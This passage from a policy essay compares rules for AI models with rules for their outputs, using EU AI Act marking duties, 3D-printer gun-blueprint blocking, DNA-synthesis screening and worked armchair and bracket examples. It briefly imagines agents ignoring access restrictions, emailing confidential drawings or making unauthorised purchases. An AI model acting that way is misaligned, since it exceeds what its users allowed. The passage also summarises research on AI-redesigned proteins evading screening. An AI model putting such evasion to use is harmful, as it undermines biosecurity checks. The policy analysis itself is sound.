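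Meta signed this code after rejecting the earlier one. Writing for the company in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) says people need tools to identify AI-made media as it becomes more photorealistic. The main technical objection to marking such media is that cropping or converting a file can remove the marks. The Act requires marking only as far as is technically feasible, so the duty is realistic but the marks remain imperfect.

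### Gun parts and 3D printers

New York and California have chosen to regulate 3D printers, the machines that turn a design into a physical object. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's law on 27 May 2026, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026). California's Assembly gave a similar bill final approval by 60 votes to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), and it became law on 26 September.

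Both laws aim to stop people from printing untraceable guns. Software would compare every design sent to a printer with a digital library of gun parts and block any that are too similar (Fortune, 2026). Expert panels first have to set standards for the software. Printers would need it from 2029, or later in New York if the experts find that it isn't yet feasible.

The June version of California's bill required manufacturers to attest that their printers contained the blocking technology before the state would list the printers for sale, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) also describes a new crime of deliberately disabling the technology.

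The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes both laws. Its *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) argues that the blocking can't work and threatens privacy and free speech. Its *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* adds that nearly all gun violence involves commercial firearms, and that printer manufacturers could use the technology to collect data and lock in their customers. Supporters can reply that the target is guns without serial numbers, and that the law delays the requirement while experts study it. New York's lawmakers also amended the text to reduce the risk to people who share files lawfully.

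Courts may have to decide how far such laws can go. Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* discusses whether a blueprint's code is closer to protected speech or to a gun component. The answer matters more for New York's restrictions on the files than for a check inside the printer.

False alarms are a practical problem because gun parts are rare among the things people print. Suppose one design in 100,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 95% of gun parts but wrongly rejects 0.1% of harmless designs. Out of 100,000 designs, it would reject on average about 100 harmless ones and one gun part, so about 99% of the rejected designs would be harmless. The software could reject a bracket with two holes, for example, because many mechanical parts have plates, tubes and holes similar to those in gun parts.

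The printer checks a generator's mesh and an agent's CAD design the same way. It also checks parts a person drew by hand, which no AI law would cover.

### DNA orders

A protein designed on a computer can't do biological harm until someone makes it. Most laboratories order the DNA that encodes a protein from a specialist company. In *DNA-synthesis screening*, the company compares the order with known dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have done this voluntarily since 2009.

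A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. Many biosecurity researchers support a legal duty to screen because, without one, a customer refused by one company can try another that doesn't screen. Companies worry about the cost and about delays to harmless orders, but a duty covering every supplier would at least keep those that screen from losing business to those that don't.

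AI makes dangerous sequences harder to recognise because screening software mostly looks for similarity to known ones. GPT-6.2 has redesigned binding proteins that still worked with about half of their amino acids changed. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested commercial screening software on AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, and some products missed many of them. After the suppliers updated their software, it caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The study made none of the proteins and tested the software only on computer-generated designs.

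The experiment supports both sides, because screening can adapt but needs regular updates and will probably always miss something. Some laboratories also have machines that make DNA on site, and a rule that covers only commercial orders would not apply to that DNA.

### The same armchair, made in two ways

Suppose a furniture company wants a photorealistic picture of its new armchair for an online advertisement in the EU. It could generate it with an image model, or have an agent build the armchair in Blender and render it. The two pictures look the same, and both make the fabric look better than it is.

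| Who | Image model | Agent in Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | General-purpose duties if the model meets the test | General-purpose duties, probably including those for systemic risk |
| Company supplying the AI system | Must mark the picture | Must ensure the agent identifies itself as AI where that isn't obvious; duty to mark the picture unclear |
| Developers of Blender | Not involved | No marking duty for ordinary rendering |
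| Furniture company | Must label the picture as a deep fake | Depends on whether the picture counts as AI-generated |

In the first route, the picture is AI-generated, so the supplier of the image system must mark it. The European Commission lists pictures that mislead customers about a product's appearance as deep fakes, so the furniture company must also add a visible label.

Several exemptions apply to the second route. The agent's Python script needs no mark because it is source code, and a 3D mesh needs none either. The guidelines also exclude content that comes from "simple data processing", with a rendered frame as the example. If this exclusion is read literally, nobody has to mark the finished picture.

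Other passages suggest that the render does need marking. The marking duty can apply when an agent's action produces an AI-generated picture that people will see. It covers 3D images in their final form, even though the mesh behind them is exempt. An agent that chose every shape, material and light has arguably generated the picture, and Blender has only calculated how it looks from the camera. This reading fits the purpose of the law better, because the customer is equally likely to mistake either picture for a photograph. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a cautious supplier would mark the render.

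The label has the same problem, since a deep fake must also be AI-generated or AI-altered. But EU consumer law still prohibits the furniture company from misleading customers about a product's main characteristics, whether the company used an image model, an agent, a human artist or a camera.

The result could change if the agent in the second route uses an image generator to make the fabric pattern and wraps it around the armchair, because the final picture then contains AI-generated material. The pattern's watermark may not survive rendering, and a signed record attached to the pattern's file wouldn't carry over to the new picture, so the supplier of the combined system can't rely on the generator's mark and has to add its own.

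### The same bracket, made in two ways

Suppose the machine builder needs a bracket to hold a safety guard on a packing machine. A specialised generator such as Arko-T could write the CAD program in one pass, or a general agent could design the part in FreeCAD. Both produce the same solid with two 6 mm holes.

The agent's developer has to document its general-purpose model and, if the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, assess systemic risks. Arko-T's developers don't have to do either, as the calculation above shows, and the developer of a mesh generator probably wouldn't either.

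Neither design file needs an AI mark, because a CAD program is source code and the Commission exempts meshes. Another exemption covers strictly technical outputs, such as engineering designs, that a limited group of professionals use inside the companies concerned. It no longer applies if the builder shares the output outside those companies. An AI-generated picture of the bracket in a sales brochure, for example, could need a mark.

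The safety of the finished machine is regulated separately. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, applies from 20 January 2027 (AREA, 2026). The company that sells the packing machine must make sure it meets the health and safety requirements. If the bracket breaks and the guard falls off, the company's duty is the same whether an agent, a generator or an engineer chose the hole size.

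The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and changed the rules for AI inside machines. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved most of the regulation of such AI from the AI Act to the machinery rules to avoid overlap between the two. EUROGIP notes that the essential health and safety requirements still apply in full. The change would affect the packing machine if it used AI to detect a worker's hand, but not if AI had only helped to design its bracket.

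The law therefore treats the bracket more consistently than the armchair picture. The relevant question under machinery law is whether the guard stays on, while the duty to mark the picture depends partly on how it was made.

### If general agents prevail

If general agents take over most of this work, regulators could reach many fields by supervising a few companies. For example, a test of whether a model ignores access restrictions is relevant to its work in CAD, Photoshop and accounting software. Of the five kinds of rules, only those for models and harnesses can prevent harm during the work, such as an agent emailing a confidential drawing to the wrong supplier.

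But supervising the largest models wouldn't be enough, because small models such as Qwen3.8-27B can become capable agents with good tools or training. By the estimate above, a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold, compared with about 36 trillion for Qwen3, an earlier generation.

The developer of such a model would still have the basic EU duties, but some of the documentation duties would not apply if it released the model under a genuinely open licence. Anyone could then run the model on their own computer, where the developer couldn't monitor its use or withdraw it.

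Regulators would also have to test agents with their tools. A safety test of the model alone might miss both what it can do in a good harness and how well that harness restrains it.

Even perfect supervision of models can't determine whether a particular use is lawful. When an agent creates a picture of an armchair for a furniture company, for example, it can make the chair look better than it is without doing anything dangerous. The agent's developer can't compare the picture with the real fabric, so the furniture company has to remain responsible for doing so.

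### If hybrid systems prevail

A hybrid system can combine a heavily regulated agent with lightly regulated specialised models. In protein design, testing the agent alone would be misleading, because specialised models such as ESMFold2 do part of the work far better than the agent. A test of only ESMFold2 would miss the help that an agent gives someone who doesn't know how to use the model.

One remedy is to require developers of the most capable agents to test them with the best specialised tools that users can obtain. This would show what the agents and tools can do together without imposing heavy duties on every small laboratory that releases a model. But the tests would cost more, and developers would have to repeat them when an important new tool appeared.

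Restricting the agent isn't sufficient. Anthropic limited protein design in Claude Fable 5, but an expert can run the same specialised models from a fixed script, without the agent. Only a rule on the specialised models or the DNA order would affect that expert. Restrictions on the agent mainly affect people without that expertise, which may still prevent some misuse.

The second gap is in documentation. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for the companies that build on them, but those rules place no equivalent duty on developers of narrow music or mesh generators. A company that builds a hybrid system may therefore know the limits of its agent but not those of the generator the agent calls.

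Contracts can fill part of this gap. The law firm William Fry advises companies that build on other suppliers' models to obtain warranties and evidence that the required marks are present and persistent. This works between businesses, but a user who downloads a free generator usually has nobody to ask for a warranty.

It may also be unclear who is responsible when an agent is combined with a specialised generator. A company that sells such a hybrid under its own name must meet the marking duties for the whole system, and a firm that assembles one for its own use can take on the same duties. But if a hobbyist connects an agent from one company to a generator from another, no business has put the combined system on the market. Each supplier has duties only for its own product, and the hobbyist is exempt as a private user.

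### How far rules for outputs can go

The best argument for regulating outputs is that it treats the same result the same way. The customer needs a guard that stays on and an accurate picture of the armchair, however the companies made them. Such rules also last longer. If agents replace image models next year, a ban on misleading advertisements will not need amending, but a list of regulated model types might.

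Rules on the output rather than the model can also be cheaper for developers of harmless tools. If the law requires a machine to be safe, nobody has to decide whether the text-to-3D model used to design it is general enough to regulate. This approach suits most of the work covered here, from brackets to songs, where the likely harm is a faulty product or a deceived customer.

Output rules work less well when a mistake can't be undone. A safety inspector can reject a bracket before anyone uses it, but a regulator who finds a deepfake after an election can only punish the person responsible. DNA screening applies before a dangerous organism is made because waiting for the finished product would be too late.

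Output checks only work if there is a place to carry them out. DNA suppliers and machine builders are businesses that a regulator can find. But a picture can go straight from a private computer to millions of viewers, and a check built into printers can't stop someone who builds a printer without it. Some harmful acts, such as an agent's unauthorised purchase or break-in, have no output to inspect.

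Rules for the output and for the firm that uses it should therefore come first for most of the things in these experiments. Rules for models are worth the burden they impose where an agent can act harmfully on its own, or where a specialised model could help someone cause harm on a large scale. The EU could improve its marking rule by basing it on whether AI determined what a viewer sees. The armchair made in Blender would then need the same mark as the one from the image model, but a scene created by a person would not need a mark just because software rendered it.
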